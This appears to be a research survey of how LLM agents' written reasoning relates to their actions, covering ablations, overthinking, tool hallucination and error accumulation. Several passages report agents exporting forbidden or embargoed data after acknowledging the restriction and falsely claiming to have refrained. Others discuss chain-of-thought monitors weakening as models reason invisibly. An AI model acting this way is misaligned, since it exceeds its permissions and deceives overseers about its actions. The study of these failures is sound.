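The case against interleaving is weaker than the table makes it look. To limit costs, the researchers ran GPT-4 and Claude on 60 games each and only the GPT-3.5 models on the full 134. The March GPT-4's 20-point gain is therefore the difference between 14 games and 26. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the gain of roughly 3 to 37 points. For Claude, which went from 34 games to 30, the interval runs from a 25-point loss to an 11-point gain. The June GPT-4's 13-point gain could also be chance. (The intervals in the published paper are narrower, but they have the width that 100 games would give, whatever number the model actually played.)

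GPT-4's baseline is also odd, because almost every change to its thoughts raised its score, even reversing the sentences. The June release won 70% of its games with no thoughts. This is good evidence that ReAct's thoughts hurt this model, but placebo thoughts hurt it nearly as much, which suggests that the problem was the format more than the reasoning. The original prompt probably suits GPT-4 badly, so the gain from moving the thoughts is weak evidence about interleaving in general.

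Claude's results suggest that the content of the thoughts does matter. Placebo thoughts cut its wins from 34 games to 18, a loss of between 10 and 44 percentage points by the same rough calculation. But task-relevant thoughts that explained the exemplars' failures also cut its score to 30%.

The dependence on exemplars is the most robust result, since every model's success rate collapsed when both exemplars came from another task. But the dependence also appears without interleaving. Verma and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with all the thoughts placed before the actions, and its success rate fell from 46.6% to 28.3% with one exemplar from another task and to 10.4% with two.

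Part of the dependence on exemplars may have little to do with reasoning. The basic prompt was a sentence of instruction followed by two exemplars, so the agent also had to learn the commands from the exemplars. An agent that must heat an egg, but has seen only exemplars of putting things away, has never seen the command for heating. Missing commands can't explain every drop in success, though. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at putting an object away fell from 18% to 0% when its exemplars showed heating, which also involves picking things up and putting them down. Its success rate also fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed one object being moved and the task involved two.

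The researchers also found that the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, which they took as a sign that the models could not act on their own thoughts. But Haiku never managed to write correctly formatted actions in any game, so its 90% mostly reflects formatting errors. The figures also need a comparison with agents that write no thoughts, which may produce just as many invalid actions. A model can also produce an invalid action by faithfully following a bad thought.

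Bhambri and colleagues describe two attempts to put a pencil on a shelf, one of which failed, plausibly because of interleaving. In that run, the ordinary ReAct agent found the pencil, went to the first shelf and wrote that because the shelf was empty, it needed to find another. The next shelf held a mug, so it wrote that it needed an empty one. It continued this way until it decided that nowhere in the room would accept the pencil. In the other run, where all the reasoning came before the actions, the agent wrote one plan and succeeded.

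The bad inferences in the first run were about observations, so a plan written before any observation can't contain them. But such a plan also can't include a sensible reaction to a surprise. This matters less in ALFWorld, because its rooms don't change unless the agent changes them.

### Newer models and other tasks

The published paper's second benchmark, WebShop, gives little evidence because no model scored above 8% with any prompt. It is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find a product that fits a description. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o scored zero because it kept adding justifications to its actions, which the game's software could not parse. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, got 89% from GPT-4o on 55 ALFWorld tasks, also with ReAct. The zero therefore reflects the interface between the model and the game,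 not the model's ability to plan.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment of removing thoughts on newer models. They used 55 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Each cell shows the success rate with thoughts, then without.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6% → 76.4% | 70.9% → 78.2% | 27.3% → 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% → 83.6% | 70.9% → 87.3% | 30.9% → 32.7% |
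| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% → 80.0% | 78.2% → 70.9% | 43.6% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1% → 94.5% | 76.4% → 89.1% | 30.9% → 43.6% |

Removing the thoughts improved seven of the twelve results. Each task is worth 1.8 points, so many of the differences amount to only a few tasks. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six fewer tasks on ALFWorld, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three more. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, so they presumably kept reasoning internally when the prompt no longer asked for thoughts.

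Removing the exemplars had a much larger effect on ALFWorld. GPT-4o fell from 89.1% to 5.5% and Llama from 83.6% to 10.9%. The reasoning models fell less, DeepSeek-R1 to 63.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70.9%. On HotpotQA, no model lost more than two points. This fits the idea that exemplars serve as instructions for using the environment, since ALFWorld has its own command language and a Wikipedia search needs little explanation.

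A scratchpad for reasoning can still help a recent agent. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule behind a few coloured grids. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing an agent's scratchpad cut the cost by 32% but lowered its score from 57.5% to 51.75%, a statistically significant drop. The experiment could not separate the benefit of a private scratchpad from that of producing more text.

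A scaffold can also let the agent think at every step but delete each thought before the next turn, so the agent has to reason from scratch each time. MiniMax (2026), the developer of the M2 models, tried this and reports that keeping earlier thoughts gave consistently better results, especially on long searches and software tasks. It gives no figures for the comparison, and it was testing a design it had already adopted.

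Reasoning at every step may be unnecessary for some tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a comparison on data-processing tasks with tools. Agents that planned everything first and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, and used one-third to one-half as many tokens. The survey limits this finding to well-defined tasks.

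### Overthinking

Agents built on reasoning models may also overthink, which Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define in *The Danger of Overthinking* as relying excessively on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They gave 19 models real bugs to fix from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from GitHub issues. They report 4,018 trajectories in the abstract but 3,908 in the results section.

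"The Danger of Overthinking" describes three patterns. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent keeps elaborating its plans and hardly acts. In *rogue actions*, it responds to an error by issuing several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first has worked. In *premature disengagement*, it stops because it has predicted the outcome, without checking it. An agent ordering a coffee filter would be doing this if it reported that the filter was on its way before the order tool had replied.

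Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory for these patterns from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the fix had worked. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20 trajectories. Models with higher average scores fixed fewer bugs. Among reasoning models, each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and among the others about 16 points lower. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2. (The introduction calls this "nearly three times higher", but it is about 1.6 times.)

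These are correlations between models that differ in many other ways. Smaller models, for instance, scored higher for overthinking, but they are generally worse at fixing bugs anyway. The score also overlaps with failure, because giving up too early is one way to fail. A judge that looks for it will tend to give failed runs higher scores even without seeing the result.

The paper's headline gain of "almost 30%" is relative. OpenAI's o1 has a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how much it reasons. At low effort, it fixed 21.0% of the bugs. When the researchers ran it twice on each bug and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. A single run at high effort fixed 29.1%.

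More reasoning therefore worked better than less, which complicates the thesis. The high-effort runs also had a slightly lower average overthinking score, 2.4 against 2.8. Cuadron and colleagues write that the low-effort score was 35% higher, but these averages differ by about 14%. They suggest that a larger reasoning budget may curb overthinking. Their score is best understood as a measure of how often an agent neglects its environment, not how long it reasons.

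The main argument for choosing between several low-effort runs is that it costs less. Over the whole benchmark, two low-effort runs per bug cost $800, three cost about $1,200 and reached 30.3%, and one high-effort run cost $1,400. These figures apparently exclude the cost of the judge. A judge given the simpler job of picking the better fix might have done as well.

The interface made a bigger difference than either method. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs when it wrote actions as ordinary text and 47.7% when it used its built-in format for tool requests, while its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Some of the apparent overthinking was therefore probably trouble with the format, although the researchers note that the same switch brought only a modest gain on a separate tool-use benchmark, from 36% to 41%.

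Training for reasoning did not always raise the score. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, while the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

Zhou and colleagues saw related behaviour in their tests, where reasoning models sometimes wrote out a series of future actions and the observations they expected, instead of waiting for real ones. On a test of calling tools with the right parameters, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored 16%, and the researchers traced this to invented data. The three non-reasoning models scored between 83% and 89%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86%, so reasoning models don't have to behave this way.

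### Training for reasoning and invented tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent tools more often. The model received requests that it could answer only with a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named village, but the tool was withheld. There were two tests of 296 requests each. In one, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that it could not help. A model judge counted *tool hallucinations*, cases where the model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

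The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. The data, reward and settings were the same for both, but only one version had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Training | Hallucination with no tools | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
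| Tool use with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training with reasoning greatly increased invented tool use in this model, but the reason is less clear. The model that reasoned also learned the task much better, as its reward shows, so it may have picked up a stronger habit of calling tools because its training was more effective. A comparison at equal reward would help to separate this explanation from an effect of reasoning itself.

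But a habit of calling tools can't fully explain the rise in tool hallucinations. When Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model only on school mathematics problems, without tools, its tool hallucinations also rose as training went on. A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the increase either. On a standard test of that ability, the model trained on tool use with reasoning scored 59.8%, down only slightly from 62.4%.

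The evidence from other models is mixed. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs hallucinated on 74.3% of requests when no tools were available, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version, but this training changes much besides reasoning.

Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because a user can switch their reasoning on and off. With an irrelevant tool, switching it on raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of four requests. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool and from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools, and both changes could be due to chance. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models also included an instruction to think and then call functions, which may have made them less likely to decline.

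These results also show that a reasoning model doesn't necessarily invent tools often. When no tools were available, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on invented them at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 34.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B before any of this extra training.

Yin and colleagues had less success in repairing the damage. Telling their trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate at which it did so only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but two remedies tried on one small model are limited evidence for that claim.

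All of these tests used single requests, so interleaving did not cause the hallucinations. In a running agent, the scaffold would normally return an error for a call to a nonexistent tool. The danger is greater when the model also invents the tool's output, as some models did here, because the invented output then remains in the context like any other text.

### What changing one component can isolate

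Ablations can show that a component affects performance, but they measure only a net effect. If a change rescues a share $g$ of tasks and breaks a share $b$, the success rate moves by

$$\Delta = g - b$$

Claude 3 Opus won 30 games with its thoughts at the front, down from 34. It might have lost four games and gained none, or lost nineteen and gained fifteen. A difference near zero is therefore compatible with thoughts that help in many games and hurt in many others. A study of failures needs $g$ and $b$ separately, which means comparing the runs game by game.

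Changing an exemplar also changes several things at once. Moving the thoughts to the front makes them conditional, reduces the number of turns and puts the plan further from the later actions. The front-loaded agent still receives an observation after every action and still has its earlier actions in its context. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the thoughts between actions, not of the feedback, and failures that occur in both versions could still come from the loop of actions and observations.

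*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) came closer to separating a decision from its history. In its version of ALFWorld, the model writes a note for each possible action, predicting what the game would show next, and then rates the actions with the notes in context. These notes are not quite ReAct thoughts, since the agent writes one for every option before choosing.

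The researchers first took 1,590 fixed decisions and changed only the notes. Using the models' own predictions as notes changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and using neutral filler of the same length changed it by at most 1.1. Shuffling the predictions between actions lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, so the models were using the notes.

Chen and Chen then ran full games, in which the same kind of note raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. The predictions were poor. When the agent went to a new place because its note had put the target object there, the object was there only 32% of the time. The content of the notes still mattered, since shuffling them lowered the success rate to 76.1%. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place produced six of the nine points of improvement. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes help by putting what the agent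 already knows next to the choice it has to make, so it doesn't have to search a long history. With Gemma-4-31B, the predictions added six points, but the benefit of repeating earlier observations was too small to distinguish from chance.

The two tests differ in more than the length of the history. The single, fixed decisions came early, typically at the third step, and the researchers chose the options, whereas in full games the agent proposed its own. Even so, a developer who had tested the notes only on single decisions would have concluded that the notes had no effect.

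## Measurements of whether the stated reasoning governs the action

Written reasoning can fail to govern an action either because the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning or because the action doesn't follow from the conclusion. Suppose the coffee-filter agent writes that the catalogue lists nothing for the K200 and that it must not order a part it can't match. If it concludes that it should order the F-30, its conclusion contradicts its reasoning. If it concludes that it should ask the user but orders the F-30, its action contradicts its conclusion. Failure tables usually count both as reasoning-action mismatch, although a developer would fix them differently. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) makes a related distinction between a reasoning gap and an execution gap in agents that operate phones.

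### From conclusion to action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or DeepSeek-Reasoner. Each agent wrote its reasoning, then a line beginning "DECISION:" with one of four moves (fold, check, call or raise), and finally the move in a format the game's software could read. A program compared the decision line with the final move.

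Wang also tried using a second program to infer the conclusion from the prose. It searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found.

| Model | Mismatch, using the phrase search | Mismatch, using the decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

The much higher rates in the middle column come mostly from parsing errors. When an agent named two moves, for example by writing that it could call but that raising was stronger, the program often picked the wrong one. The program found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's responses and 76% of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek's reasoning arrives in a separate field, so the phrase search had almost no text to search, and only 62% of DeepSeek's responses included the decision line.

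These figures show that a mismatch rate means little unless the study explains how it identified the conclusion. The mismatch shares in labelled transcripts may not be inflated to the same degree, because people and model judges are better than a phrase search at identifying conclusions.

Another explanation for the low rates is that the decision line and the move are close together in the same output and use the same four words, so the model only has to copy one into the other. Agents seem less reliable when the conclusion takes another form. In an example from *Mind the GAP* (2026), a frontier model received a manipulative request in a pharmaceutical setting. It replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same response it called the tools that retrieved and exported the forbidden data.

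*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' refusals in chat with their tool use on 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models used tools to act on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The chat and tool-use results came from separate runs, so they don't show an agent contradicting itself within one run. They do suggest that what a model decides to tell a user poorly predicts which tools it will call.

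*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a similar gap in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The prompt asked the model to calculate a score for each option and choose the highest. The model's calculations identified the right option 89% of the time, but the model did not reliably choose that option.

### From reasoning to conclusion

In the poker games, the step from reasoning to conclusion failed more often. For this test, Wang had the agents write four labelled lines before each move: their estimated chance of winning (the *equity*), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the price of staying in the hand, as a share of the pot after paying it:

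$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

A player who must pay 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. Ignoring later betting, calling is profitable on average if the chance of winning is higher than that. The rule in the prompt was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

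In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, and 0.42 is almost twice that. Haiku restated the rule correctly, but then wrote that it would call and that its hand was too marginal to justify a raise. Its inputs were plausible and its move matched its decision, so the only failure was in applying the rule.

Haiku made 1,928 usable decisions, and 62% of them matched a reference move computed from simulated hands. Wang sorted 653 of the others by cause. The agent had misjudged its equity by more than 0.15 in 38% of these and misapplied the rule in 33%, and the other 29% were close calls. The 218 misapplications amount to 11.3% of all usable decisions, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. These rates may be too low, because Wang looked for misapplications only among moves that differed from the reference.

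In 99.5% of its misapplications, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that trouble with the arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. But raising is the boldest move available, so any error when the rule requires a raise has to be cautious. If the rule required a raise in most hands, even random errors would be mostly cautious. The size of the errors is better evidence against bad arithmetic, since Haiku's equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

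Wang then told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and to raise even with a hand that looked weak. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and the share of moves matching the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. This suggests that Haiku could often do the comparison, but another judgement overrode it.

That judgement may sometimes have been good poker, since the rule is crude and ignores how opponents bet. Even so, a designer cannot assume that an agent will follow a rule it has just restated correctly. Including a similar rule in the prompt, without asking for written reasoning, also did not reliably improve play for any of the three models.

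An agent can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a test that scores only answers would miss. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly answered "Animorphs", a series of children's books. It reached this answer by remarking that a phrase in the question reminded it of one of the books. It never checked that connection, which already assumed the answer.

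### The gap between belief and action

An agent's text may leave out information that the model has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an agent's moves with information recovered from inside the model. The agent, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At each step, it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The analysis covered 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions.

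The calculation needs two estimates. *Probes*, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, give a probability $\hat q(s)$ that the model represents itself as being in state $s$ (its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open). A second procedure infers from the agent's choices how much it values each state, written $g(s)$. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the *belief-action gap* is

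$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The gap is the value the agent gives up by taking action $a$ instead of the best action under its estimated belief. In the paper's constructed example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so the gap is 1.48 for an agent that moves right and zero for one that moves up.

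Okcu and colleagues had the model choose a move before reasoning and compared it with the move it chose afterwards. They also calculated how much the agent would gain from learning its exact state before choosing. The two quantities add up to the *expected regret*, which compares the chosen move with the best move in each possible state.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
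|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of learning the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The belief-action gap fell by 43%, but this probably overstates the improvement, because a vaguer belief tends to shrink the gap by itself. If the estimated position is spread over the whole grid, moving right looks good from some squares and bad from others, so no move looks much worse than the rest. The probes did recover the model's position less well after reasoning, and their accuracy on states not seen in training fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Expected regret is less susceptible to this problem, and it fell by only about 15%. On the unseen states, it fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

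The value estimates are also rough. The agent had four moves to choose from, and the estimates predicted 29% of its choices on new states before reasoning and 45% afterwards. The researchers fitted the before and after estimates separately, so the two sets may not be on quite the same scale.

The belief-action gap measures whether the agent's move fits the information in the model. It can't show whether the written reasoning governed the move, because neither estimate uses what the agent wrote. Three decisions show a misfit more plainly. In each, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

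### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's choice developed as it reasoned. They took 1,276 decisions from 95 trajectories, stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points in each, and made the model choose a move immediately. They defined *commitment* as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed. Median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the move the agent eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter.

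About half of a typical trace therefore came after the choice had settled. This later reasoning looks like justification for a decision already made, but some of it may have been a real check that happened to confirm the choice, because the point of commitment is visible only in hindsight. The preferred move changed six times on average before that point, and even when the probability of the eventual move was above 0.9, there was still a 9% chance that the preference would change again. The content of the reasoning also changed after commitment. The share of sentences working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%, and fewer sentences described the grid.

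The agent usually stated its choice well after settling on it. In the 753 decisions with a clear announcement, the median delay was 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some of this delay comes from how an announcement was defined, since one didn't count if the agent mentioned another move after it. Still, a developer who looks for the decision in the sentence that announces it will probably be looking too late in the reasoning.

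At each stage, the researchers also asked the model six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move came with a change in whether those answers were correct. In 66 of the 161 cases where the preference switched from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. A developer looking for a factual error behind a bad move may therefore not find one.

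### What transplanted reasoning shows about cause

If the model chose its action independently of the written reasoning, replacing that reasoning would have little effect. Okcu and colleagues tested this with 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They cut off the borrowed reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length.

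The model mostly followed the borrowed reasoning. On average, it gave the move from the other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and the move that belonged to the current grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in just 5.8% of cases, and a single planted sentence recommending a different move often redirected it.

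So the text has a causal effect on the move, at least in this model. But the result for the shortest cut is puzzling. In the agent's own traces, the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth, yet a transplanted tenth raised it to about 0.6 or more. The transplanted decisions may have been unusually clear.

The grid agent had no memory of earlier steps, so it could base its action only on the borrowed text and the current grid. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a similar test on agents that depended on their history. Their agents had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Background events sometimes switched a file between locked and unlocked. The agent was told which file had changed but not whether it was now locked. It could work this out only from the earlier steps, all of which stayed in its context. The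 agents used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the file in the 114 histories where it was locked, and moved it in 45 of the 114 where it was unlocked. When the researchers gave it the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. The same change took Qwen3.5-9B from never moving the locked file to moving it in 41 of 104 cases. In these cases, both models acted on the supplied reasoning even though their own histories contradicted it.

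The researchers then edited only the model's statements about whether the file was locked and left the rest of its reasoning in place. This changed the move in only one pair. The action apparently followed the plan in the text, and correcting a fact behind the plan did not change the plan. This fits the poker results, where the action nearly always followed the stated decision but the decision did not always follow from the inputs.

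The exception was Qwen3.5-9B in a second set of histories, where the file's lock was switched once after the start. Swapping the reasoning made little difference there because, after reasoning, the model rarely moved the file in either version. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning in these histories.

Other tests show that the content of the reasoning matters, not just its length. On identical histories, Qwen3-8B broke the locking rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason first, and in 6% with its own reasoning. With filler of the same length, the rate was 47%. An accurate table of every file's lock and location lowered it only to 32%, so the agent often moved a locked file even when it had the right facts.

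Old thoughts can also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi picked moments where an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced that its lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its earlier notes and in 10 of 75 when it could not. This failure comes from interleaving, because the event history was the same and only the agent's notes differed. When the agent could see its notes, fresh reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21.

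The same notes were useful while they were accurate. When they correctly described a file as locked, they cut unsafe moves from 19 to 3 in another 75 cases. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping all earlier reasoning lowered the rate of rule-breaking from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent also produced new reasoning at each step.

These experiments are the best evidence that written reasoning can cause an action, but they used models with at most about 20 billion parameters, in environments with a few files or a few dozen squares. A transplant also inserts text that the model would be unlikely to generate in that situation. The link between text and action could be weaker in a larger model, because it might detect the contradiction and restart its reasoning, or do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

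### Agents that identify a problem and go ahead

Some studies ask a model a question and then check whether it acts on its own answer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools a task required and separately had them attempt it. On tasks that required tools, Qwen3-235B without reasoning named the right tools but failed to use them in 43.9% of cases, and answered wrongly but used the right tools in 1.3%. The gap between these rates was 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the reasoning version of the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning reduced the gap from 10.0 to 3.9 points.

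Reasoning seems to have narrowed the gap between knowledge and action, but much of this may come from a greater readiness to call tools. On tasks that needed no tools, Qwen3-235B with reasoning avoided calling them 19% of the time, compared with 45% without reasoning. The version without reasoning correctly answered that it needed no tools on only 8% of these tasks. It apparently answered that tools were necessary almost regardless of the task, so its good answers on the other tasks are weak evidence of knowledge.

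The gap often remained on other tasks. On tasks that needed no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that none was needed but used one anyway 23% of the time without reasoning and 42% of the time with it. On tasks that needed tools for only some of their parts, GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, named the right tools but used the wrong set 57% of the time.

GPT-6.1, a newer reasoning model, also made most of its mistakes on situations it could describe correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested it on 19,663 saved situations from agent tasks, asking for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation. The model chose the wrong action in 11.6% of the situations, and in 85% of those cases it answered every factual question correctly.

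GPT-6.1 still made errors more often when it misread the situation, at a rate of 29.9% when it got at least one fact wrong and 10.5% when it got every fact right. Most of its errors fell in the second group because that group made up 94% of situations. The questions may also have missed something that the choice depended on. One fast model that chooses without writing any reasoning gained 16 points of accuracy when told the next sub-goal in ALFWorld, but at most 5 when told facts.

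These studies use separate questions to test what the agent knows, so that knowledge may not have played any part in its decision. *AGENTABSTAIN*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes cases where the agent stated the problem during the task. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of a task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version where it should refuse or ask. In one case, GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, wrote that it would "just do an internal-style brief analysis", and revealed the protected content. In another, an agent said that a required word-counting tool was missing and then carried out the later steps anyway.

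Liu and colleagues call this *half-acknowledgment*. They chose their 25 case studies to illustrate distinct patterns, so the cases can't show how common it is. They also report that in 74% of failures where the problem could emerge only during the run, it had already appeared in a tool result before the agent went ahead. They conclude that such failures are mostly due to a lack of compliance, not a lack of awareness. But the model may not have taken into account a warning that was in its context. The cases where the agent wrote the problem down are more convincing evidence that it was aware.

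### How far a trace can be trusted for diagnosis

In the transplant experiments, changing the reasoning text changed the action, which gives some support to Yao and colleagues' idea of correcting an agent by editing its thoughts. But if a developer corrects a wrong fact without changing the plan, the agent may well carry on as before.

Traces show where reasoning went wrong better than they show why. In the poker example, the labelled lines show that Haiku had the right rule and did not apply it. Haiku wrote the remark about a marginal hand after the decision line, so the remark may be a justification added later rather than the reason. Changing the instructions and counting the misapplications again gave better evidence of the cause.

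An unlabelled trace is harder to use because the agent may settle on a choice long before announcing it, and a bad choice need not come with a false statement. The agent's closing message can also be false. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, agents acted on the request and then claimed to have refrained in 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back. For GPT-5.1, this happened in about one in ten of the runs where the task was to change something rather than just report. Developers should check such claims against the record of tool calls.

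Systems that monitor an agent's reasoning for trouble also depend on this written text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A harmless-looking trace is therefore becoming weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, though a clear warning in a trace is still worth acting on.

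## Measurements of loops and accumulating errors in long runs

A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair mistakes, it completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, it completes 100 steps correctly in about 37% of runs.

The same reasoning gives the number of steps $H_s$ after which the success rate has fallen to $s$:

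$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing a task falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to one half after 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that a small gain on short tests can mean a large gain in the length of task a model can finish. They offer it only as an illustration, because real models sometimes correct themselves and their accuracy varies during a run.

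### Recovery and self-conditioning

An agent that can recover from its errors succeeds much more often. If it notices and repairs half of them, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to $0.995^{100}$, or 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the rate rises to 90%.

*Self-conditioning* cancels some of this gain. The term means that a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors. Suppose the agent still repairs half of its errors, but its error rate rises from 1% to 3% after the first one, whether or not it repaired it. Its success rate is then

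$$0.99^{100} + \sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{k-1} \times 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.985^{100-k} \approx 0.51$$

The term before the sum covers runs without errors. The sum covers runs in which the first error comes at step $k$, the agent repairs it, and none of the remaining steps does lasting damage. If the error rate rose to 10% instead of 3%, the success rate would be 41%. It could never fall below 37%, because an agent that has made no errors has none in its context. Self-conditioning therefore affects the success rate only in tasks where the agent could otherwise recover from its first mistake.

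### An experiment with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how reliably models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words were the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

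All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when it answered without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns. The models could look up single numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long conversations, but they got worse when they had to keep a running total.

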